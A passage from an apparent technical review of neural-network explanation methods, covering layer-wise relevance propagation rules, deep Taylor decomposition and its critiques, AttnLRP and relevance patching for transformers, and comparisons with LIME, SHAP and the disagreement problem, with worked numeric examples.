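where the sums run over all neurons j that i feeds into. For a ReLU unit, x_j / z_j is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not, and these are also the slopes of the ReLU function. The last sum is therefore the ordinary chain rule for ∂f/∂x_i, so R_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i. The same step applies to each lower layer until it reaches the inputs.

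The proof requires that the denominators include the biases and that ε be negligibly small. LRP must also start from the score, before any softmax or similar function turns it into a probability. In max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several activations, all the relevance must go to the neuron with that activation.

Near-zero sums do no harm in this case because the denominators cancel. A ReLU unit with a sum of 0.1 also has an activation of 0.1, so its relevance is also small unless the slope is very large. Arras and colleagues point out that computing gradient times input directly avoids the fractions, so it doesn't need a stabiliser, whose size would be somewhat arbitrary.

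The equality does not hold for other activation functions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the basic rule then amounts to gradient times input, except that LRP replaces the slope of the activation function in the chain rule with the ratio of the function's output to its input. For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, the slope at an input of 2 is only 0.07, but the ratio is 0.48. LRP therefore still passes relevance through units that contribute very little to the gradient.

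The sigmoid function, which turns a logit into a probability, causes a worse problem because its output at 0 is 0.5, not 0. At an input of 0.01, its slope is about 0.25, but the ratio of its output to its input is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid units because the relevance was concentrated on a few features.

These results complicate the original case for LRP, because in a ReLU network the basic rule multiplies the gradient at the input being explained by that input. Bach and colleagues had argued that derivatives at that point were not useful for their purpose, and they described LRP as making no use of gradients. The alpha-beta rule does give different results, as the two-unit example shows.

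An objection that Srinivas and Fleuret raised against saliency maps also applies to layer-wise relevance propagation. For example, two networks can have the same probabilities even though the logit for class A is 2x₁ − x₂ in one and 4x₂ in the other. At the point (1, 1), the basic rule assigns x₁ and x₂ relevances of 2 and −1 in the first network and 0 and 4 in the second. Both results divide the logit correctly, but they can't both explain the probability.

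If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling every input doubles the score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* uses this property to show that gradient times input, summed over all the inputs, equals the score exactly. Multiplying gradient by input amounts to comparing the input with one that is almost zero everywhere. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues object that this reference point is usually far from the real input, and they blame the distance for spurious negative relevance.

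### What makes up a score and what would change it

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between a slope and a share with two investments. A model predicts that a person's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the predicted total is $115,000. The slopes are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, which would add almost ten times as much to the total in the second investment as in the first. But the first investment's share of the total is $105,000, and the second's is only $10,000.

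The same difference appears in images. Samek, Montavon and colleagues found that the score for a photograph of a scooter was highly sensitive to pixels in the empty street, where painting motorbike-like shapes would have raised the score. LRP highlighted only parts of the scooter.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers networks that model a chaotic system, where small changes can have large effects. It recommends LRP more for checking which variables the network relies on than for finding where the system itself is unstable.

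A decomposition also depends on what zero stands for. Under the basic rule, an input of 0 always gets a relevance of 0. If the refused loan applicant had missed no payments, "missed payments" would have had no relevance in the linear model, even though a clean record counts in an applicant's favor. If the input were instead the number of payments made on time, the clean record would get a share of the score.

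### Shapes, photographs and digits

Bach and colleagues demonstrated their methods on four kinds of image. They displayed the results as heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its relevance.

For the first two, they used bag-of-words classifiers, a popular alternative to neural networks at the time. Such a classifier describes many small regions of an image, compares them with a vocabulary of typical patterns, and passes the totals to an SVM. LRP works through these stages in reverse, dividing the score among the patterns, then among the regions that matched them, and then dividing each region's relevance equally among its pixels.

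One classifier learned to detect polygons in tiles of 102 by 102 pixels, with negative examples that contained only circles or nothing. When the researchers applied it to overlapping tiles of a larger picture and averaged the heatmaps, the polygons had positive relevance, the circles had weakly negative relevance, and the empty areas were close to zero. The training labels had not included the positions of the shapes. This was only partly a test of LRP, because the classifier was an SVM whose score did not split into one term per pattern. For that step the researchers used a Taylor decomposition, which takes the gradient at a nearby point where the score is zero and multiplies it by the distance from that point to the input.

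The second demonstration used photographs from Pascal VOC 2009, an image-recognition contest, and an SVM whose score did split into such terms. Faces and hands counted as evidence for "person", but hair alone did not. Blue sky counted towards "aeroplane", as participants in the contest's workshops had already suspected. The tails of aeroplanes consistently counted against it. Wood and plaster with a fur-like texture counted towards "cat". These findings suggest that the classifiers relied partly on backgrounds and textures, but the evidence comes from a small number of pictures.

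The third demonstration used neural networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The largest networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 units, and the best of them classified 99.2% of digits correctly. Bach and colleagues coded white pixels as −1 and black ones as 1, so that the blank background could also have relevance. For a handwritten 4, the gap at the top was strong evidence for "4" and against "9", which would have a stroke there. For a 3, the missing strokes on the left supported "3" and counted against "8", while the middle stroke supported both.

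The heatmaps looked similar for ReLU and tanh networks. The researchers took this as a sign that LRP does not depend on the type of neuron. But they had used the basic rule without a stabiliser, so their ReLU heatmaps were the same as gradient times input.

The last demonstration applied LRP to the ready-made Caffe network, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet contest. The heatmaps highlighted a rooster's comb, the red spots and head of a black widow spider, and the rim and handle of an espresso cup. Patterned wallpaper behind a table lamp got little relevance, which suggests that LRP does more than mark strong edges. A tabby cat's fur had high relevance, but so did the road under the cat, which was similar in colour and texture.

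The amount of negative relevance in these heatmaps depended heavily on the rule. The epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, and raising ε to 100 removed much of both. The alpha-beta rule produced mostly positive heatmaps because its setting fixes the negative messages from each neuron at half the size of the positive ones. A user who saw only one of these heatmaps could easily attribute an effect of the rule to the network.

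Bach and colleagues judged most of these results by eye, and they admitted that it was unclear how to evaluate a heatmap "beyond simple visual assessment". The main exception was a test on the digits, in which they inverted the pixels with the highest relevance and the score fell. They also showed two failures, both photographs of toilet paper, and attributed them to the network, whose scores for that class were low. That may be true, but no heatmap can count against LRP if the network is blamed for every bad one. The cat on the road raises the same difficulty, because we can't tell from the heatmap whether the network really treated the road surface as fur or the rule put relevance in the wrong place.

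## Choosing a propagation rule, from image networks to language models

Conservation alone can't justify one propagation rule over another. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) developed deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind the positive-only rule, to provide a further justification. It compares each neuron's activation with a nearby point, called a root point, where the activation would have been zero.

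### How the root determines the rule

For a photograph of a building, a good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred so that the network no longer detects it. Finding such a root for a whole network requires a slow search that may fail. Montavon and colleagues therefore find a separate root for each neuron, which requires only a formula.

The unit relu(2x₁ − x₂) from earlier has an activation of 3 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Any point where x₂ is twice x₁ is a root. Each input's relevance is its weight times its distance from the root. In every row of the table except the last, both inputs can range from 0 to 3.

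| How to reach the root | Root | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the nearest root | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Lower only the inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Move x₁ towards its minimum and x₂ towards its maximum | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Set both inputs to zero | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 |
| Raise only x₂ | (2, 4) | 0 | 3 |

Montavon and colleagues choose among the first three based on the values the inputs can take. The nearest root suits inputs without limits, and it divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Lowering only the inputs with positive weights gives the positive-only rule, which they use for ReLU activations, since these can't be negative. The third choice suits pixels, whose brightness has a minimum and a maximum. Setting both inputs to zero gives the basic rule.

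However, the range of the inputs alone doesn't determine the choice. The nearest root in the example contains no negative numbers, so ReLU activations could also take those values, but the positive-only rule uses a different root. Montavon and colleagues search along a single line because the nearest permissible root can be hard to find. They also require every relevance to be zero or positive, which assumes that the network detects no evidence against the class.

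Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on a network for detecting a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The rule for pixels gave slightly blurred heatmaps that covered the whole digit. For two large image networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, they used the pixel rule in the first layer and the positive-only rule in all the others. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's fin in one photograph and both frogs in another, and were similar for the two networks. Montavon and colleagues took this similarity as a sign that the method works regardless of architecture. But the heatmaps would also be similar if they depended more on the photograph than on the network.

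### Too much freedom in choosing roots

A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and its slopes can change at each border. Its slopes at a root in another region may therefore be quite different from those at the input. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge these regions. The usual rules also don't ensure that roots stay inside them. In a random three-layer network, every rule they tested produced some roots outside the input's region. Some roots gave the same network output as the input, so they couldn't explain that output.

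Sixt and Landgraf also show that if the roots are fixed, the procedure is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the difference between the input and its root. With a root of zero, this is gradient times input, the method that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on. If the roots change with the input, the relevance includes an additional term that the theory leaves almost unconstrained, and they conclude that the theory can then justify any explanation.

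The table shows some of this freedom in a single neuron. Its last row gives all the relevance to x₂, using a root that ReLU activations could reach. The only objection to that root is that others are closer. A derivation from deep Taylor decomposition is therefore weak evidence that a rule is right. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview of LRP that advises users to ask "what kind of explanation is most understandable". Users who follow this advice may choose an explanation that is plausible but not faithful.

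### Why maps for different classes look alike

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a more practical problem with the positive-only rule. It produced almost identical heatmaps for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

This happens because the rule averages relevance at every layer. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. One class starts with all its relevance at the first neuron, and another with all its relevance at the second. One layer down, the first neuron has 70% of the relevance for one class and 40% for the other. After two layers the figures are 61% and 52%, and after four they are both 57%, so the starting point hardly matters. The upper layers can still change the total relevance, but that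 difference disappears when software rescales the heatmap for display.

Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passed 150% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and −50% to the other, the shares would still add up to 100%, but the gap between the classes would double at every layer. Sixt and colleagues state the general result using matrices. Under the positive-only rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every input into a multiple of the same pattern.

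The theorem concerns an unlimited number of layers, so the researchers also tested real networks. They inserted random relevance at an upper layer and compared the patterns that reached the lower layers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. With the positive-only rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. In two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the patterns also converged under the alpha-beta rule with its 2015 setting, although that rule includes negative contributions. Giving negative contributions more weight reduced convergence in VGG-16 but made the heatmaps noisy.

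The basic rule did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged, which supports their explanation.

They suggest that researchers had overlooked the problem partly because most test photographs contain only one kind of object. Sixt and Landgraf later examined the positive-only rule in a network that answers questions about rendered scenes, where other researchers had found that the rule's heatmaps highlighted the right objects. They trained a similar network and compared heatmaps for 1,000 cases. Asking a different question changed the heatmap, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question did not. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so a new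 question changes the activations that the rule uses. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object without explaining why the network chose its answer.

### Different rules for different layers

Researchers had already noticed that some heatmaps did not depend on the class, and had proposed remedies. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used the basic rule in an image network's final, fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, which respond to small areas of the image. This restored the dependence on the class. But Sixt and colleagues found that in VGG-16, the final layers mainly made broad areas of the heatmap brighter or dimmer without changing the detail within them. The heatmap might show whether the cat or the dog mattered, but it could not reliably show which part of the cat mattered. The remedy did not work for ResNet-50, because its later convolutional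 layers already mix information from most of the image.

Another remedy is a contrastive map, which subtracts a heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the class in question. In the two-neuron example, subtracting one class's result from the other's after four layers leaves about +0.8% at the first neuron and −0.8% at the second. This correctly shows which neuron favoured the first class, but it relies on the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Sixt and colleagues object that contrastive maps leave the convergence unchanged.

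The gamma rule is a compromise between the basic and positive-only rules. It multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before distributing the relevance. For contributions of 4 and −1 and a relevance of 3, a γ of 0 gives 4 and −1, as in the basic rule, while a γ of 1 gives about 3.4 and −0.4. As γ grows, the result approaches 3 and 0, as in the positive-only rule. The user has to choose γ, and often a different rule for each type of layer. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution methods to choices that papers don't state, including modified propagation rules.

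*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the heatmaps represent the input information a network uses, not scores for the inputs. On this view, the heatmaps may still be useful, but users shouldn't treat them as shares of a class score.

### What goes wrong in a transformer

Language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An attention layer lets each token collect information from others. The layer computes a query for that token, and a key and a value for each token the information can come from. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The layer's output for the token is the weighted average of the values.

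The basic rule assumes that a layer's weights are fixed, but attention weights depend on the text. An attention layer therefore multiplies two quantities that both come from the input, and gradient times input counts their product twice. If the quantities are 0.5 and 4, their product is 2, but the method assigns 2 to each, for a total of 4. Softmax is a separate problem because it returns equal, nonzero weights when all its scores are zero, so no score accounts for that part of the output.

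Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which divide their inputs by a measure of the inputs' overall size. Doubling all the inputs to such a layer therefore leaves its output almost unchanged. As a result, gradient times input adds up to almost zero, and nearly all the relevance disappears.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. To fix this, it treats the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation layer as constants, which makes both layers linear. But no relevance reaches the queries and keys, so the explanation doesn't show why the model attended to one token more than another. Arras and colleagues add that early implementations did not apply LRP in the feed-forward blocks, the ordinary neural layers that alternate with attention.

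### AttnLRP step by step

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended the rules to softmax and to the products inside attention. Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 1.1 and 0, which softmax converts into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Their values are 4 and 8, so the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. Suppose the output's relevance is also 5.

AttnLRP first divides the 5 between the two terms of the sum, which get 3 and 2. It then splits each term's relevance equally between its two factors, which avoids the double counting. The first weight and value get 1.5 each, and the second weight and value get 1 each.

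The relevance of the weights, 2.5 in total, then passes through softmax to the scores:

relevance of score i = score i × (relevance of weight i − weight i × total relevance of the weights).

For the first score this is 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.41. For the second it is 0, because the score is 0. The first result is negative because the first token's value of 4 is below the weighted average of 5, so more attention to that token would have lowered the output. The 2022 method would have assigned relevance of 3 and 2 to the values and none to the scores.

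The two scores together receive a relevance of −0.41, while the weights had 2.5. AttnLRP assigns the difference to a hidden bias that represents softmax's output for zero scores. Achtibat and colleagues prefer this because they found that forcing the totals to match could make the numbers unstable. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP divides the score's relevance between them the same way as before. It uses the epsilon rule for linear layers and passes relevance unchanged through activation functions and the divisions in normalisation layers.

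All these rules follow from deep Taylor decomposition, but with different reference points. Achtibat and colleagues use the actual input for softmax and zero for normalisation, because using the actual input there would lose almost all the relevance. Both choices are sensible, but the theory would have permitted others, so Sixt and Landgraf's criticism still applies. The case for AttnLRP therefore depends mainly on tests.

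For images and ordinary text, Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of the input from most to least relevant, then repeated the test in the reverse order. They measured the area between the two curves of the model's output, where a larger area is better. For question answering, they counted how often the most relevant token was inside the correct answer.

| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
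|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| LRP with constant attention | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP scored highest in every column, though it tied for first on Flan-T5-XL. Its gain on photographs came mostly from the gamma rule, which it used in that test. Adding the gamma rule to the 2022 method raised that method's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new attention rules added only another 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that tuning γ remains crucial for image transformers.

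The question-answering scores measure only plausibility, since a model may also use words outside the marked answer. They also depend on which measure is used. On Mixtral, the overlap between positive relevance and the answer was 0.72 for AttnLRP and 0.83 for AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside the attention layers.

AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass if it recomputes activations to save memory. Even the less compute-intensive methods that suppress tokens one at a time need a forward pass for each token, or 1,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens.

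### Relevance for a token's position

A transformer needs separate information about word order because attention alone treats the text as an unordered set. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Others, including LLaMA, rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions of LRP assign no relevance to this positional information.

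When a model adds a position vector to each token's vector, Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance of each entry in the sum in proportion to the two parts. If an entry is 3 from the token plus 1 from its position and has a relevance of 2, the token gets 1.5 and the position 0.5. When a model encodes position by rotation, they calculate positional relevance from the queries and keys in every layer. The final map adds up only the positive relevance from the token and all the layers. They prove that their propagation rules satisfy conservation, but the map may not add up to the score because it leaves out the negative values.

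They compared their method with AttnLRP by adding or removing tokens in order of relevance. On film reviews with LLaMA 2-7B, their method raised the main score from AttnLRP's 0.779 to 0.796. With LLaMA 3-8B, it raised the score from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions but only from 0.559 to 0.562 on predicting the next token. Positional relevance alone scored 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, also slightly better than AttnLRP.

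Some of the gain comes from how the method combines the layers. Without separate positive totals for each layer, its score on the film reviews was 0.759, lower than AttnLRP's. The paper also reports that the method reduced one measure of error by 51% for a smaller LLaMA model, but its table shows that this figure is for positional relevance alone. The full method reduced the error by 39%. On image transformers, the full method was better at identifying patches the model could do without, but in half the comparisons it was worse at identifying the patches that mattered most.

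### From input tokens to the model's components

LRP also assigns relevance to every neuron between the input and the output. Achtibat and colleagues used this to study how a small language model, Phi-1.5, completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One highly relevant neuron responded to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store. The experiment shows that these neurons affect the output, but not that AttnLRP finds such neurons more reliably than other methods.

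Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues provide a better test in *RelP* (2025). They wanted to find circuits, the groups of components responsible for a particular behaviour. The standard method, activation patching, runs a model on two similar prompts, copies one component's activation from one run into the other and measures the change in the output. This requires a separate run for each component. Attribution patching approximates the change faster by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient.

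Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from LRP, calculated by dividing a component's relevance by its activation. A component with a relevance of 6 and an activation of 3 has a coefficient of 2. If its activation is 1 for the other prompt, RelP predicts that copying in that activation would change the output by 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects of all the components.

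Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both approximations on eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 100 pairs of prompts about one person giving something to another. The model had to name the recipient. For the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects of real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. This is strong evidence because the test compares LRP with measured effects, although the prompts came from only three sentence templates. On a separate task, subject–verb agreement in a small model, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

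RelP treats attention weights as constants, as the 2022 method does, so its success doesn't show that AttnLRP's softmax rule is necessary. The best rule for ranking components may also differ from the best rule for ranking input tokens.

Recent papers also use LRP within other methods. *CRANE* (2026) adds up each neuron's relevance over all tokens to look for neurons that serve particular languages. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules during text generation to reduce false statements about images. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version of AttnLRP to forecasting models. It multiplies each input by a modified gradient and averages the absolute values over many cases. This gives a global measure of each variable's influence but doesn't show whether that influence is positive or negative.

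Programmers usually have to write propagation rules for each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that software already records to compute gradients. This could make LRP easier to use on new models, but someone still has to choose a rule for each operation.

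## Why the methods give different answers

Two methods can give different explanations of the same output without either being wrong. A model with two inputs is enough to show this. Suppose a bank's fraud model flags a payment if it comes from a new device or from a foreign country. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if these warning signs are present and 0 if they are absent, and let the model's output be

f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

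The output is 0 if neither sign is present and 1 otherwise. The payment being explained has both signs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same function to show that gradients can miss important inputs.

### Four explanations of one flagged payment

At (1, 1), the expression 1 − x₁ − x₂ equals −1, so the maximum is 0 and stays 0 if either input changes slightly. The gradient is therefore (0, 0). That correctly describes the effect of a small change, but it does not mean that the two signs have no effect on the model's output.

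Written as a network, the model has one ReLU unit, h = relu(1 − x₁ − x₂), and the output 1 − h. At (1, 1), h is 0, so the whole score comes from the output's bias, the constant 1. The basic rule of LRP therefore assigns all the relevance to that bias and none to the inputs. The epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma rules do the same, because they also distribute relevance according to each term's contribution. These results correctly describe which terms added up to the score.

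LIME runs the model on all four combinations of signs. Suppose a combination with k signs removed gets the weight a^k. LIME's kernel has this form if the distance is the straight-line distance between lists of ones and zeros, with a = exp(−1/σ²). Whether or not x₁ is present, the combinations that contain x₂ then have a share 1/(1 + a) of the weight. Because of this independence, the surrogate's weight for x₁ is simply the average output with x₁ minus the average without it. With x₁ the output is always 1. Without x₁ it is 1 only if x₂ is present, so the average is 1/(1 + a). Each sign therefore gets

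1 − 1/(1 + a) = a/(1 + a).

With equal weights (a = 1) this is 1/2, the average effect of a sign when the other is equally likely to be present or absent. It falls to 0.27 with a kernel width of 1 and to 0.02 with a width of 0.5. It approaches 0 as the kernel narrows because almost all the weight then goes to combinations with at most one sign missing, and removing only one sign never changes the output.

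This result requires an intercept, which is missing from the formula Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. Without one, each sign gets (1 + a)/(2 + a), which falls only from 2/3 to 1/2 as the neighbourhood shrinks.

For BETA, suppose the data contain 25 payments with each combination of the two signs, all the weights in the objective are 1, and one region covers everybody. The rules "new device: flag" and "foreign country: flag" both apply to the 25 payments with both signs, and this overlap lowers the score by 50 points. Changing the second rule to "foreign country and no new device: flag" removes the overlap but adds a predicate, which lowers the score by one point. The rule for the payment with both signs is then "new device: flag", which leaves out the foreign country. Swapping the two signs gives the same score, so the data provide no reason to include one rather than the other.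 A separate rule for payments with both signs would include both, but the rules for flagged payments would then need six predicates instead of three.

| Method | New device | Foreign country | Question with this correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation vector | 0 | 0 | What would a very small change do? |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 0 | Which terms added up to the score? |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does each sign matter on average? |
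| BETA | Named | Not named | What is enough for a flag? |

A customer might also want to know that the bank would have accepted the payment only if both signs had been absent. None of the four explanations of this payment shows this, although BETA's full set of rules does.

Shrikumar and colleagues point out that removing one input at a time also fails here. Their method, DeepLIFT, avoids the problem. If its reference input is (0, 0), h falls from 1 to 0, which raises the output by 1, and DeepLIFT gives each sign half of this rise. But when a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the same rule assigns the entire contribution to the smaller input, even though both matter. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added another rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

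### Neighbourhoods and losses

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain many of these differences by treating explanation as local function approximation. A method alters the input x₀ at random and chooses the simple model g with the smallest average loss:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over the random alterations ξ.

The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ measures how poorly g approximates the black box f there. Han and colleagues show that eight methods fit this description with a linear g.

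| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Input plus noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Some features removed, with more weight on small removals | Outputs |
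| KernelSHAP | Some features removed, with more weight on very small and very large removals | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature removed | Change in output |

For the flagged payment, the output is constant across all the altered inputs that the gradient uses, while LIME's altered inputs include the payment with no signs. Narrowing LIME's kernel does not turn LIME into a gradient, because LIME still removes whole features. If each sign had a strength of 0.6, the output would be 1 and the gradient would be zero. But removing either sign would lower the output to 0.6, so LIME's weights would approach 0.4 as the kernel narrowed.

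The account directly covers two of the four methods, gradients and LIME. Han and colleagues explicitly exclude LRP because two networks that compute the same function can get different relevances. For example, relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) matches the fraud model's output for all inputs of zero or more. At (1, 1), its two units have activations of 2 and 1. The positive-only rule sends all the relevance in this network through the first unit and gives each sign 0.5, but in the original network it gives each sign 0. The basic rule gives each sign 0 in both networks. In ReLU networks, it equals gradient times input, so the account covers it indirectly. The account doesn't cover BETA because Han and colleagues consider only local attributions.

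They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If an explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its largest error is at least d. Here, d is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of the same type can achieve over all inputs. For the fraud model with inputs between 0 and 1, the best linear model is 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and d is 0.25. The gradient at (1, 1) corresponds to a constant prediction of 1, which is exact nearby but wrong by 1 at (0, 0). The theorem is modest, since the second neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody cares about. But it means that nobody can identify the best explanation of a complicated model without first choosing a neighbourhood. That choice also affects which method does best when researchers test explanations by altering features.

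Methods can disagree even about a linear model, where d is zero. In the earlier loan example, missed payments have the steepest slope, but gradient times input gives income equal importance. Because Han and colleagues want explanations to imitate the model, they recommend methods that recover its weights when features are continuous, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad. However, these methods don't divide the score among the features.

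### SHAP as LIME with different weights

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the players are features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added to the features already present, taken over every order in which the features could be added. For the flagged payment, the first sign added raises the output by 1 and the second changes nothing, so averaged over both orders, each gets 1/2. In the review "not bad", the two opposite effects of "bad" cancel, as they did for LIME with equal weights, so "bad" gets 0 and "not" gets 0.3.

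Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions within the class of additive explanations:

- The attributions and the intercept add up to the model's output.
- A feature that is absent gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

They also show how to obtain these values from LIME's regression. It must use squared error, no complexity penalty, and the weight

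π = (M − 1) / (C(M, k) × k × (M − k))

for a version that keeps k of M features, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose them. This is KernelSHAP. With four features, a version that keeps one or three gets a weight of 0.25, and a version that keeps two gets 0.125. LIME's kernel, by contrast, gives less weight the more features are missing. The Shapley weight is infinite for the complete and the empty input, which forces the surrogate to match the model on both. For the flagged payment, the intercept must therefore be 0 and the two weights must add up to 1. The other two versions count equally, so the best fit is 1/2 for each sign. LIME with equal weights gives the same two numbers, but an intercept of 0.25, so its surrogate predicts 1.25 for the full input.

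Lundberg and Lee place LRP in the same additive class, as a version of DeepLIFT in which every neuron's reference activation is zero. This explains LRP's result for the fraud model. The unit h is 1 when both signs are absent, but LRP uses 0 as its reference, so it treats h as unchanged.

SHAP's values are unique only for a given definition of an absent feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two common definitions, which give the same values only if the features are independent. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and both features are 1 for half of all payments and 0 for the rest. For a payment where both are 1, SHAP gives x₁ 0.5 and x₂ 0 if it replaces absent features with values drawn from the data regardless of the features present. If it instead averages the output over payments that match the features present, each feature gets 0.25. The model ignores x₂, but x₂ still gets credit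 because its value is enough to predict the output.

### How often explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) began with interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

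The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. One explanation might rank missed payments first, income second and debts third, while another ranks income first and missed payments second, with the same signs.

| Measure | What it compares | Example, using the top two where relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | The same, in the same position | 0 |
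| Sign agreement | The same, with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Whole rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to two tables (COMPAS and German credit data), a collection of news sentences and a set of photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Han and colleagues' account predicts this division, which arises partly because the first pair produces slopes and the second produces slopes multiplied by inputs.

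The methods disagreed more on text, where most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, disagreement depended on the size of the features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP over image patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad over single pixels. High scores can also be misleading. The COMPAS comparison used the top five of only seven features, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

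In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it and gradient times input in 7%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date and how well the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the disagreements, and only two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86% combines the first two groups.

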